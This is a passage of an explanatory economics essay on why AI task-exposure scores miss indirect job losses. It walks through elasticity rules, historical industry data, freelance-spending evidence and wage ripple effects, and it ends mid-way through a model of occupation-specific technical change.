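# Indirect Job Losses from AI That Task-Exposure Studies Miss

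## What do AI exposure scores measure, and which job losses do they leave out?

An AI exposure score measures what share of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Economists, statistical agencies and international organizations use these scores to judge which workers AI is most likely to affect. Occupations with high scores may have direct job losses, in which employers cut jobs because AI now does the work.

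AI can also cause indirect job losses, which result from changes in prices, spending, purchases or competition for work, whether or not AI can do the jobs that are lost. Suppose an insurance company replaces half of its claims clerks with software. The restaurant across the street then sells fewer lunches and lets a dishwasher go, even though nobody has automated the dishwashing. These changes can also add jobs. If the software makes insurance cheaper, policyholders may spend the savings on eating out, and the restaurant may end up hiring. An exposure score for dishwashers doesn't measure either effect.

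### From task lists to a score

Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes roughly a thousand occupations as lists of tasks. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the best-known set. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They took 19,265 tasks and considered whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. The raters were the authors themselves, annotators who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models, and one of those models, GPT-4. They sorted the work into three classes:

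- No exposure: the LLM does not halve the time, or the quality suffers.
- Direct exposure: the LLM halves the time through an ordinary chat window.
- Exposure through software: the LLM alone is not enough, but someone could build a tool on top of it that halves the time.

A task in the direct class gets a rating of 1, a task that needs extra software gets ½, and an unexposed task gets 0. The occupation's score is the weighted average:

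score = (weight of task 1 × its rating) + (weight of task 2 × its rating) + …

The weights add up to one. An occupation might have ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed only with extra software, and three are not exposed. Its score would be (3 × 1 + 4 × ½ + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.5. The score would be 0.3 if the tasks that need extra software counted as 0, and 0.7 if they counted as 1.

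Using the half-credit version, Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks could be affected, and about 19% were in occupations where at least half could be. They had raters imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year unless the user supplied it. The systems of 2026 are far more capable than that.

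Exposure scores depend heavily on how much credit they give for software that did not yet exist. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that roughly 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks affected by LLMs with simple interfaces. The share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is counted. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, re-rated the O\*NET tasks with seven newer models. Their main index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did with half credit, but more with no credit. They call the amount of credit "a choice that no data can settle".

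The other steps also add error. Task lists are incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers to build new lists for six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. Ratings vary when an AI model supplies them. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and more than 20% of the labels changed. Averaging can also mislead, since a minor task may count as much as a central one. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that their method gave barbers a fairly high score.

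Some exposure scores are based on abilities or observed AI use rather than task ratings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combine five sources to sort US occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. For one source, Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications related to the abilities that occupations require. Two others are task ratings of the kind described above. For the remaining two, researchers at Anthropic and Microsoft matched conversations with their companies' AI products to lists of work tasks and activities.

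Usage data record what people do, but only on one company's platform. The Anthropic measure also counts only tasks that were already rated as within AI's reach in 2023, so it is not an independent check on those ratings. The methods also rank occupations differently. According to a review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about their own use of AI and found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption across occupations.

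### Caveats that did not travel

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method. They did not predict when employers would adopt LLMs, and their definition of exposure covers tools that help a worker as well as tools that replace one. They said that their annotators came from too narrow a range of occupations, and that the analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks poorly describes how people do their jobs. They also left aside how LLMs might affect total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used to produce it. This omission matters for indirect losses and gains because many of them begin with cheaper production.

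The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its exposure categories do not forecast employment, wages, adoption or replacement, and that a "low" rating does not mean AI will leave an occupation unaffected.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, argue that the 2023 caveats got lost as the scores came into use in policy. The team, from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, traced the scores through later work by universities, companies and governments. Policymakers want to know which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, but the scores measure only what one early-2023 model could do with a list of American tasks. A companion article, Cohere Labs' *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), reports that the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the European Parliament have cited the 2023 paper, and that US Senate proposals refer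 to it.

Researchers who apply AI exposure scores outside the United States have to translate American job categories into other classifications, and a Danish study could include only occupations with a clear match. Lund and colleagues report a replication in which Michelle Yin and coauthors gave the original rubric to three newer models. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

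Their critique, though, is mostly about time, place and the treatment of work as a bundle of separate tasks. It mentions indirect effects only in passing, noting that scores cannot show how effects "will propagate through complex occupational networks and labor markets". Fixing the other problems they list would still leave those effects unmeasured. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, short-order cooks, stonemasons and carpenters' helpers. A newer model and a better task list might raise the dishwasher's score a little, but the score still wouldn't reflect the loss of customers at the restaurant across the street from the insurer.

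Defenders of AI exposure scores can acknowledge their limits and still find them useful. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* calls the scores "conjecture", but argues that they are a useful stand-in for research and for deciding where to aim government support, because detailed measurements of how workers use AI do not exist. Agencies already use the scores in roughly this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses exposure estimates to choose which occupations its staff should research before adjusting ten-year employment projections, and it adjusts them only where the evidence is convincing. California's Employment Development Department welcomed the federal categories as a tool for monitoring the labor market in *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

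Exposure scores are also useful for studying indirect losses. To estimate how much business the restaurant will lose, researchers need to know which of its customers AI might displace, how much they earn and where they work. The scores are a natural starting point because they show where AI can act, but the estimate must also account for what then happens to those customers' jobs and spending.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

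The usual starting point for such an account is the task framework of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In it, production consists of many tasks, and either workers or capital (machines and software) can perform each one. Automation moves tasks from workers to capital. Three forces then act on the demand for labor:

- The displacement effect lowers demand, because capital now does work that people used to do.
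- The productivity effect raises it. Production becomes cheaper and output can grow, which creates more work in the tasks that people still perform.
- The reinstatement effect also raises it, through new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a technology reduces labor demand and pushes wages down when its displacement effect is larger than its productivity effect. If the productivity effect is larger, labor demand rises.

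Automation can raise or lower the total pay of workers in an industry. Total pay equals the value the industry adds times the labor share, the part of that value paid out as wages and benefits. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always lowers the labor share but can raise the value added. Suppose an industry adds $100 million in value and pays 60% of it to workers, and automation cuts the labor share to 54%. If value added grows to $110 million, total pay falls from $60 million to $59.4 million. If it grows to $115 million, total pay rises to $62.1 million. An exposure score would be the same in both cases because the task content of the jobs is the same.

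Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attributed the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Exposure scores cover only the displacement part of this scheme. They identify tasks where AI could displace workers, but not whether it will, since it may simply help them. They don't measure the size of the productivity effect, which depends on how customers respond. They also leave out new tasks, which aren't in O\*NET yet. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on generative AI and work, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) say they know of no academic study that systematically tried to predict new occupations. They conclude that this makes the net effect on unemployment hard to assess.

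### How one market passes a change to the next

A partial-equilibrium study examines one market and holds the others fixed. For the insurer, it might estimate how many clerks the company will employ once it has the software, assuming that clerks' pay elsewhere and local spending stay the same. A general-equilibrium study lets all markets adjust to one another, so it would also include clerks looking for other jobs, falling insurance prices, and changes in where money is spent. An exposure score is narrower than either because it includes no markets, only a list of tasks and ratings.

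Four concepts do most of the work in tracing these adjustments. The numbers below are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 5%. With an elasticity of 2, it raises them by about 20%. Employment in the industry grows only if the rise in sales more than offsets the drop in labor needed per unit. A higher elasticity therefore helps the industry's own workers, but it hurts sales in other industries. At 0.5, customers spend about 5% less in total on the cheaper product, which leaves them more money for other things. At 2, they spend about 8% more on it, and some of that money comes out of other businesses' sales.

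Income elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the buyer's income changes by one percent. If it is 1.5 for restaurant meals, a household whose income falls by 10% buys 15% fewer of them. The figure is lower for necessities, so when a town loses income, some shops lose a larger share of their sales than others.

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the change in a person's spending for each dollar of income gained or lost. Suppose a clerk at an insurer loses $50,000 in annual pay and has an MPC of 0.6. The clerk then spends $30,000 less. The insurer's $50,000 goes to its owners, to customers through lower prices, or to the firm that sells the software that replaced the clerk. If the people who receive it have an MPC of 0.3, they spend $15,000 more, and total consumer spending falls by $15,000. If their MPC is also 0.6, total spending does not fall,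 but a restaurant near the insurer may still lose business because the new spending happens in another city or on other things.

Nominal rigidity, the slowness of money wages and prices to adjust, is the reason a fall in spending can cause unemployment. When a restaurant's customers spend less, its menu prices and pay rates change slowly, so the owner cuts hours and staff first. If every price and wage adjusted at once, the restaurant could charge less, pay less and keep its staff busy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most theoretical models compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after it has fully adjusted. In between, displaced workers go through spells of unemployment, have skills that do not match the openings, and face wages that do not adjust. These losses may fade, but a model that skips the transition cannot show how long they last.

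### Five channels missing from the scores

Together, these concepts give five ways AI can change employment in an occupation without doing any of its tasks. The jobs in the table are examples of how each works, not estimates of who will lose work.

| Channel | How a job can disappear | Example job | When that job gains instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product prices | AI makes a rival product cheaper, and customers switch to it | Set builder for a photo studio that competes with AI-generated images | Cheaper images lead advertisers to run more campaigns, and enough of them still need a physical set |
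| Competition from displaced workers | People who lost office jobs apply for the same openings and push down pay or crowd out other applicants | School bus driver | AI raises hiring in other occupations and draws applicants away |
| Household spending | Laid-off workers eat out less | Restaurant dishwasher | Lower prices, or higher pay for people who work with AI, leave local households with more to spend |
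| Supplier purchases | A firm with fewer employees rents less space and orders fewer services | Office cleaner | The firm's sales grow so much that it opens more offices |
| Economy-wide demand | Total spending falls, and wages and prices adjust too slowly to prevent layoffs | Carpenter's helper on a building site | Investment, owners' spending or lower interest rates more than replace the lost spending |

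The channels affect the number of jobs differently. When former clerks apply to drive school buses, the district may employ as many drivers as before, but more people compete for those jobs, and much of the harm may take the form of lower pay. In the other four channels, employers have less work to offer. Household spending also differs from economy-wide demand. A town can lose restaurant jobs while total national spending holds up, because the money has moved elsewhere. Economy-wide demand, in the last row, applies when national spending falls, and then even a business with no connection to the insurer or its clerks can lose customers.

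Several channels can affect the same job at once. The dishwasher's restaurant may have fewer diners in the same month that more people apply for the remaining kitchen work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the related point that, because workers move between occupations, an occupation with close ties to heavily affected ones may have greater net exposure than its own task list implies. The channels can also work in opposite directions, as when cheaper insurance brings in some diners while the layoffs keep others at home.

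Exposure scores are poorly suited to measuring indirect job losses, partly because they are assigned to occupations. Two dishwashers have the same score wherever they work. If one kitchen serves an office district full of insurers and the other serves a hospital, the dishwashers' chances of an indirect job loss could be very different, because those chances depend on who the customers are, who else is looking for work nearby and how fast local prices and wages change.

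## When AI makes a service cheaper, does employment in it rise or fall?

When AI makes a service cheaper, employment in it rises only if the extra sales create more work than the AI saves. An insurer with claims software needs fewer clerks per claim, but if cheaper policies attract enough new policyholders, it may employ more clerks than before. The outcome depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond.

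### The elasticity rule

Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by a factor g. If g is 1.25, each worker produces 25% more, which is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI research, puts most gains in real workplaces between 15% and 30%.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) derives a simple rule for whether employment rises or falls. The rule assumes that labor is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces firms to pass all savings on to customers. In what follows, ε denotes the price elasticity of demand.

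1. Each unit now takes 1/g as much labor, so its price falls to 1/g of the old price.
2. Customers respond by buying g^ε times as much.
3. Employment equals the quantity sold times the labor per unit, so it changes by a factor of g^ε × 1/g = g^(ε − 1).

Employment falls if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With g = 1.25 and an elasticity of 0.5, employment changes by a factor of 1.25^(−0.5), or about 0.89, a loss of about 11%. With an elasticity of 2, the factor is 1.25 and employment grows by 25%. A bigger productivity gain enlarges both effects. If g were 2, the loss would be 29% and the gain 100%. Bessen therefore argues that faster technical change creates jobs faster where demand is elastic and people still do part of the work, contrary to the common view that it must destroy more jobs.

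### When prices fall by less

Labor is rarely the only cost of a service. Suppose wages make up 40% of the price, and rent, materials and other costs make up the rest. A 25% productivity gain cuts labor per unit by 20%, which lowers the price by 8%, from $100 to $92. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, customers buy about 18% more, but employment still falls by about 5.5% (0.8 × 1.18). The elasticity would have to be about 2.7 for employment to stay the same.

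In this case, if the service uses the same materials and outside help per unit as before, its suppliers sell it 18% more while its own staff shrinks. The price would fall further if AI also made the suppliers cheaper.

Firms with market power may also keep part of the savings. When each worker produces 25% more and labor is a firm's only cost, passing on half the savings lowers the price by 10% instead of 20%, and employment no longer rises at an elasticity of 2. The table shows the change in employment for the same 25% gain, assuming the AI is free.

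| Case | Price change | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is the whole price, all savings passed on | −20% | −11% | 0% | +25% | +56% |
| Labor is the whole price, half passed on | −10% | −16% | −11% | −1% | +10% |
| Labor is 40% of the price, all savings passed on | −8% | −17% | −13% | −5.5% | +3% |
| Labor is 40% of the price, half passed on | −4% | −18% | −17% | −13% | −10% |

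Market power does not always have this effect. A firm that keeps a constant percentage markup over its costs cuts its price by the same percentage as its costs fall, just as a competitive firm would. The price falls by a smaller percentage only if the markup grows when costs fall.

Freelancers nearly fit the first row of the table, since they sell little besides their own time and have many competitors. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, finds that when clients have the same AI tools as the worker, the price comes to be based on the shorter time the work takes with AI. Most of the freelancers used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market.

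### Textiles, steel and cars

Demand for a product can be elastic for decades and then become inelastic. Bessen traced this change in three American industries. Textile mills began using the power loom in 1814, steelmakers the Bessemer process in 1856, and Ford the assembly line in 1913. Output per worker grew quickly in all three, and for a long time employment did too. Over the nineteenth century, labor productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labor.

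Later, productivity kept rising and employment fell. Makers of broadwoven fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen's rough estimates of the price elasticity at the start and end of each industry's data fit this pattern:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
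| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, a household buys one set of clothes. As cloth gets cheaper, a second set and then curtains become worth the money, and sales climb steeply. Once most households have about as much cloth as they want, another price cut increases sales very little.

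The model fits the consumption data closely, but prices and consumption each moved in one direction for most of a century or more, so other explanations might fit nearly as well. The model also leaves out close substitutes, and employment fell below its predictions when imports grew, after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles. Still, employment grew for decades in industries that were rapidly saving labor, and that basic finding doesn't depend on the model.

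Bessen concludes that AI will increase employment where it meets large unmet needs and reduce it where customers already have most of what they want. In an early example of growth, the number of paralegals rose as the market boomed for software that searches through documents in lawsuits. Bessen limits the argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because a rapid fall in prices could saturate these markets too. Employment in cotton cloth took more than a century to rise and then fall, but a service that AI makes much cheaper within a few years might have only a short period of job growth.

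### How elastic is demand for the services AI affects?

Economists disagree about whether cheaper services will mean more jobs or fewer, largely because they have few direct estimates. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper legal and accounting work to lead to more lawyers and accountants. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Fortune (2026) replied that most demand for legal memos and financial models may already be met, in which case firms would use AI to do the same work with fewer people. It also noted that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

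The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) estimates an elasticity similar to the one needed here. It compares tasks that businesses sent to Anthropic's AI models through their own software. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. The report calls this estimate preliminary. The estimate also covers only the price of AI, which is an input, while the table above depends on how a law firm's clients respond to the price of legal advice.

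OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* combines exposure with demand elasticity and a measure of how much a job needs a human. It covers more than 900 occupations and 153.7 million US jobs, and concludes that exposure alone is "too blunt" to identify where AI may affect jobs first, much as many critics of exposure scores have argued. But the framework's reliability depends on its elasticity estimates, and there is little history to base them on for services whose prices have never fallen far.

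The elasticity rule also assumes that people do the extra work when sales grow. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops this assumption in a simulated labor market where AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. With an elasticity of 1.5, the rule predicts job growth, but unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring accounts for more of the loss than layoffs do. With elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rises by less than one point, because firms grow enough to take on AI workers without replacing people. These results are not forecasts, but they suggest that the break-even elasticity could be well above 1 if AI can fill whole positions.

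If AI does all of the work, the elasticity of demand no longer matters to the people who used to do it. Bessen wrote in 2019 that automation would remain mostly partial for the next ten or twenty years. That looks less certain now that AI agents can finish long tasks on their own.

### Why two jobs with equal scores can fare differently

Most exposure scores add up tasks as if they were independent. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the tasks depend on each other. In the model, a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product, as the failure of one O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker who no longer has to do one task spends the time on the rest.

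Suppose a consultant divides a 40-hour week equally among four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over one of the tasks, data analysis, at a quality of 0.8, which leaves the consultant 13.3 hours for each remaining task instead of 10. If quality rises in proportion to time, it reaches 1.33 on each of those three tasks. Output is then 0.8 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.9, so it nearly doubles even though the software does the analysis worse than the consultant did.

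That example favors the theory, because few people do a task a third better when they spend a third longer on it, so the direction of the effect is more plausible than its size. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating part of a job can raise the worker's pay. They also conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that better work on one makes the others more valuable.

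But higher output per worker does not guarantee more jobs. If the consultant's 1.9 counts as 1.9 times as much consulting, then g is 1.9, and the firm will need fewer consultants unless clients want a lot more advice. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* combines the O-ring model with demand in this way and adds a third factor, the number of tasks in the job. If a company spends $10 million to automate the last task that still needs a person, it saves the whole salary of everyone in that job. If 19 other tasks remain, it still has to employ people to do them. Companies therefore have more reason to automate jobs made up of a few core tasks.

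Imas concludes that long-haul truck drivers may be at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. Most of a driver's job is moving the truck safely from one place to another, and companies already run autonomous trucks commercially on some routes. One weakness is that the number of tasks in a job depends on how finely someone divides it. A driver who also inspects the truck, secures the load and deals with customers has more tasks left once the driving is automated.

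The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the steps AI carries out tend to come in chains, and that AI is used less in jobs where the exposed steps are scattered. Jobs that differ only in the order of their steps get the same exposure score. AI can run through five exposed steps in a row, but if each is followed by a step that needs a person, someone has to pick up the work and hand it back every time.

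Employers can also reorganize jobs around the technology, giving some tasks to specialists and combining others. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that exposure-based estimates can then either overstate or understate displacement. The O-ring model's conclusion that they overstate it assumes that jobs stay fixed.

### Firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested several of these ideas on publicly traded US companies. They searched résumés for employees who built AI applications, used language models to identify what the applications did, and compared those functions with the O\*NET tasks of each occupation. They then measured each occupation's average exposure within each firm and how far that exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Telemarketers and sales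 managers, for instance, had similar average exposure to customer-service applications, but the sales managers' exposure was more concentrated, which left them more unaffected work to move into.

Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters might have grown faster or slower anyway. To get around this, Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had hired in 2005–2009. Some of those universities later sent many graduates into AI jobs, which made AI staff easier to find for the firms that already recruited there. The researchers then looked at growth over five years:

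- A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5%.
- A similar rise in concentration, at a given average, raised it by about 7.5%.
- A one-standard-deviation rise in the firm's overall AI adoption added 9.7 percentage points to its revenue growth and 6.8 points to its employment growth.

Profits grew roughly in line with sales, which suggests that markups stayed fairly stable and that these firms did not keep an unusually large share of the savings.

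The three effects largely offset one another, so the net changes across pay levels were modest. Among occupations, food preparation and serving jobs lost 4.6% relative to average employment growth, even though an exposure score would have ranked them among the safest. They lost ground mainly because their employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly than the firms that did. Business and financial jobs lost 2.2%. Legal jobs gained 7.6% because the AI of that period did little legal work and their employers were growing.

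These gains and losses are all relative, because the method compares jobs and firms with each other. It therefore cannot detect an effect they all share, a problem economists call the missing intercept. It also cannot show whether adopters created new business or took it from competitors. If an insurer that adopts AI hires 100 people while its rivals lay off 100, the comparison links AI adoption to job growth, although the industry has gained no jobs. The data largely predate generative AI and leave out private companies, and the job-level estimates exclude computer occupations.

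Evidence from a much longer period gives the finding about concentration some support. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared patents with descriptions of US occupations going back to 1850. Technologies that covered most of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, reduced employment in it. Technologies that affected only a few tasks reduced it less or not at all. The pattern did not hold for 1880–1920, when the census changed many of its occupational definitions. The two studies share several authors and a model, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

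### When customers do the work themselves

The elasticity rule assumes customers still have to buy the service from someone. If they can get the same result from a chatbot, a price cut by the seller may not bring them back. A copywriter who loses work because a client switches to AI is a direct job loss. The account manager and the office cleaner at the copywriter's agency may also lose their jobs, and those losses are indirect.

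*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) documents this kind of switch using spending records from thousands of companies. Stevens, who works at Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, followed firms that paid for freelance work on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' total spending that went to freelance sites fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the freelance sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

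Stevens then compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the heaviest users spent only $0.03 more on AI, and the next group spent $0.30 more. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

These numbers probably overstate how much freelance work AI replaced. Stevens chose firms that were buying freelance work at a particular time, and some would have stopped anyway when their projects ended. The heaviest users' freelance spending was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. Firms may also have moved work to their own employees, whose pay is not in the data. Total spending on AI grew by several times the drop in freelance spending, so most of the increase must have paid for something else. The results are better evidence that many firms stopped buying freelance work than that AI can do a dollar's worth of it for three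 cents.

Job postings provide similar evidence. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research by Demirci and coauthors, who found that postings for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21% relative to more manual work, and postings for image creation fell by 17%. Posting counts can't show whether clients used AI, hired an employee or dropped the project, but Stevens's data on the same clients' AI spending make AI use more likely for at least some of them.

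### Rivals, complements and freed spending

A cheaper product can also eliminate jobs in a competing industry without automating any of them. Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a newer technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. A task-based score drawn up in 1950 could have wrongly rated the telegraph operator's job as safe, because the job could disappear without a machine doing its tasks.

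Demand rises for products and skills that people use together with AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an analysis of Upwork data by OpenAI, finds that AI-related job posts have substantially larger budgets than other posts, and that clients buy many more hours per contract at about the same hourly rate. Clients may be using AI to try more versions or take on bigger projects. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since AI-related projects might be larger for other reasons. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarizes research showing that demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning, but fell for beginners in the fields that complement AI.

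A price cut changes how much customers have left for everything else. Suppose a service has $100 million in sales, all of which goes to wages, and AI raises productivity by 25%. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment and spending on the service both fall by 10.6%, leaving customers $10.6 million to spend elsewhere. If they spend it in industries where all revenue also goes to wages, at the same pay, those industries gain as many jobs as this one lost. With an elasticity of 2, the service adds 25% more jobs, but the extra $25 million comes out of other businesses' sales. In practice the gains and losses won't match exactly, because industries differ in pay and in how much of each dollar goes to workers.

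The economist William Baumol used a similar idea in 1967 to explain why employment shifts toward services whose productivity grows slowly. Suppose 50 people process insurance claims and 50 look after children, and each produces one unit. Software then doubles the output of each claims worker. If households still want equal amounts of the two services, about 33 people will work in claims and 67 in childcare, producing about 67 units of each service. Childcare gains about 17 workers although the job itself hasn't changed. Childcare also becomes more expensive relative to insurance, because childcare centers have to match pay elsewhere without any gain in productivity.

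The result holds only if households don't switch heavily to the cheaper service. If they did, workers would move toward insurance instead. Bessen points out that Baumol's mechanism does not explain the early growth of manufacturing, when workers moved into the mills even though productivity rose faster in cotton and steel than in farming.

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, applies the argument to AI. In 1929 most US consumer spending went to physical goods, but as goods became cheaper and people richer, about two-thirds of it moved to services, which pay workers more of each dollar. Albrecht cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. If spending keeps shifting this way, money saved on AI-produced services could go to elder care, teaching and restaurants.

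Philip Trammell, whom Albrecht treats as the best critic of this view, doubts that the pattern will continue. AI could keep producing new goods and experiences that compete with human services for people's money and time. Albrecht replies that if even 15% of spending went to services that are 30% human labor, labor would still receive 4.5% of all spending. This shows only that demand for human work need not fall to zero. A fall in labor's share to 4.5% would be a catastrophe for most workers.

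Baumol's argument also concerns where workers end up, and it assumes that they all find new jobs. In the example, 17 claims processors have to become childcare workers. Bessen warns that such moves can be very disruptive even when total employment stays high, because people may have to retrain or relocate, and their new jobs may pay less.

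## What happens to other occupations when displaced workers look for jobs in them?

When displaced workers move into other occupations, pay and hiring there can change too. Economists call this a ripple effect.

Suppose a town has 1,000 office clerks and 4,000 people who drive buses, cook or look after patients, all at the same pay. Software then leaves employers wanting 100 fewer clerks. Assume that a surplus of workers equal to 1% of an occupation lowers its pay by 1%, at which point employers hire them all. The outcome depends on how many clerks can do the other jobs:

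| Clerks who move | Fall in clerks' pay | Fall in pay in the other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 40 | 6% | 1% |
| 80 | 2% | 2% |

The total pay lost is the same in every row. When clerks can move more easily, each of them loses less, and more of the loss falls on people whose exposure scores may be zero. In practice, pay falls slowly, so some of the effect is fewer openings for other applicants.

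Ripple effects also make the damage harder to measure. A researcher who compares clerks with the other workers would find a gap of ten percentage points in the first row, five in the second and none in the third, even though everyone in the third row has lost 2%.

Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, finds the same trade-off in a general-equilibrium model. In the model, switching occupations reduces the harm to workers whom AI affects directly, but hurts others who then face more competition.

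AI can also increase competition for jobs without displacing anyone. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) argues that AI lowers the expertise needed to enter some occupations, so more people can apply. Pay in those occupations then depends on whether the extra supply of workers outweighs the gain in productivity.

### The propagation matrix

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) estimated the ripple effects of earlier automation. They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much of each group's work automation took over between 1980 and 2016. They then used a "propagation matrix" to estimate the final wage changes from these direct losses.

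The matrix is a table with a row and a column for every group. Each entry gives the effect on the row group's pay when demand for the column group falls. The calculation works in rounds:

1. Automation takes tasks from one group, and its pay falls.
2. Because that group is now cheaper, employers give it some tasks that other groups used to do, and pay falls in those groups too.
3. Those groups in turn take tasks from others, and each round is smaller than the last.

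If J is the matrix for a single round, the total over all rounds is I + J + J² + …, which equals (I − J)⁻¹. The identity matrix I represents the direct effect alone.

A matrix for 500 groups has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate one by one, so Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that groups compete more closely when they are more alike, for example in the occupations they hold. They then estimated how strongly similarity affects competition.

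The direct losses and the shifts between industries would by themselves account for roughly all of the differences in wage growth between groups. Including ripple effects lowered that share to about half, because the groups that automation hit hardest passed part of the loss on to others. This result depends on similarity being a good guide to who competes with whom, and it concerns relative pay, not the number of jobs. In a later paper, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out that simple statistical comparisons between groups leave out these general-equilibrium effects, and explain how to estimate them with a full model.

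### Carpena and Galle's model of AI

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, apply similar reasoning to large language models. In the simplest version of their model, technology changes an occupation's pay relative to another's as follows:

% change in relative wage ≈ (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × % change in relative cost

The cost is what it takes to produce a unit of the occupation's output, using both workers and machines. The wage is the pay for a fixed amount of effective labor. The other symbols are elasticities:

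- σ (sigma) measures how readily employers substitute machines for workers when machines become cheaper relative to labor.
- ψ (psi) is the price elasticity of demand for what the occupation produces.
- κ (kappa) measures how readily workers change occupations. If relative pay in an occupation rises by 1%, the number of people working in it rises by about κ% relative to the other occupation.

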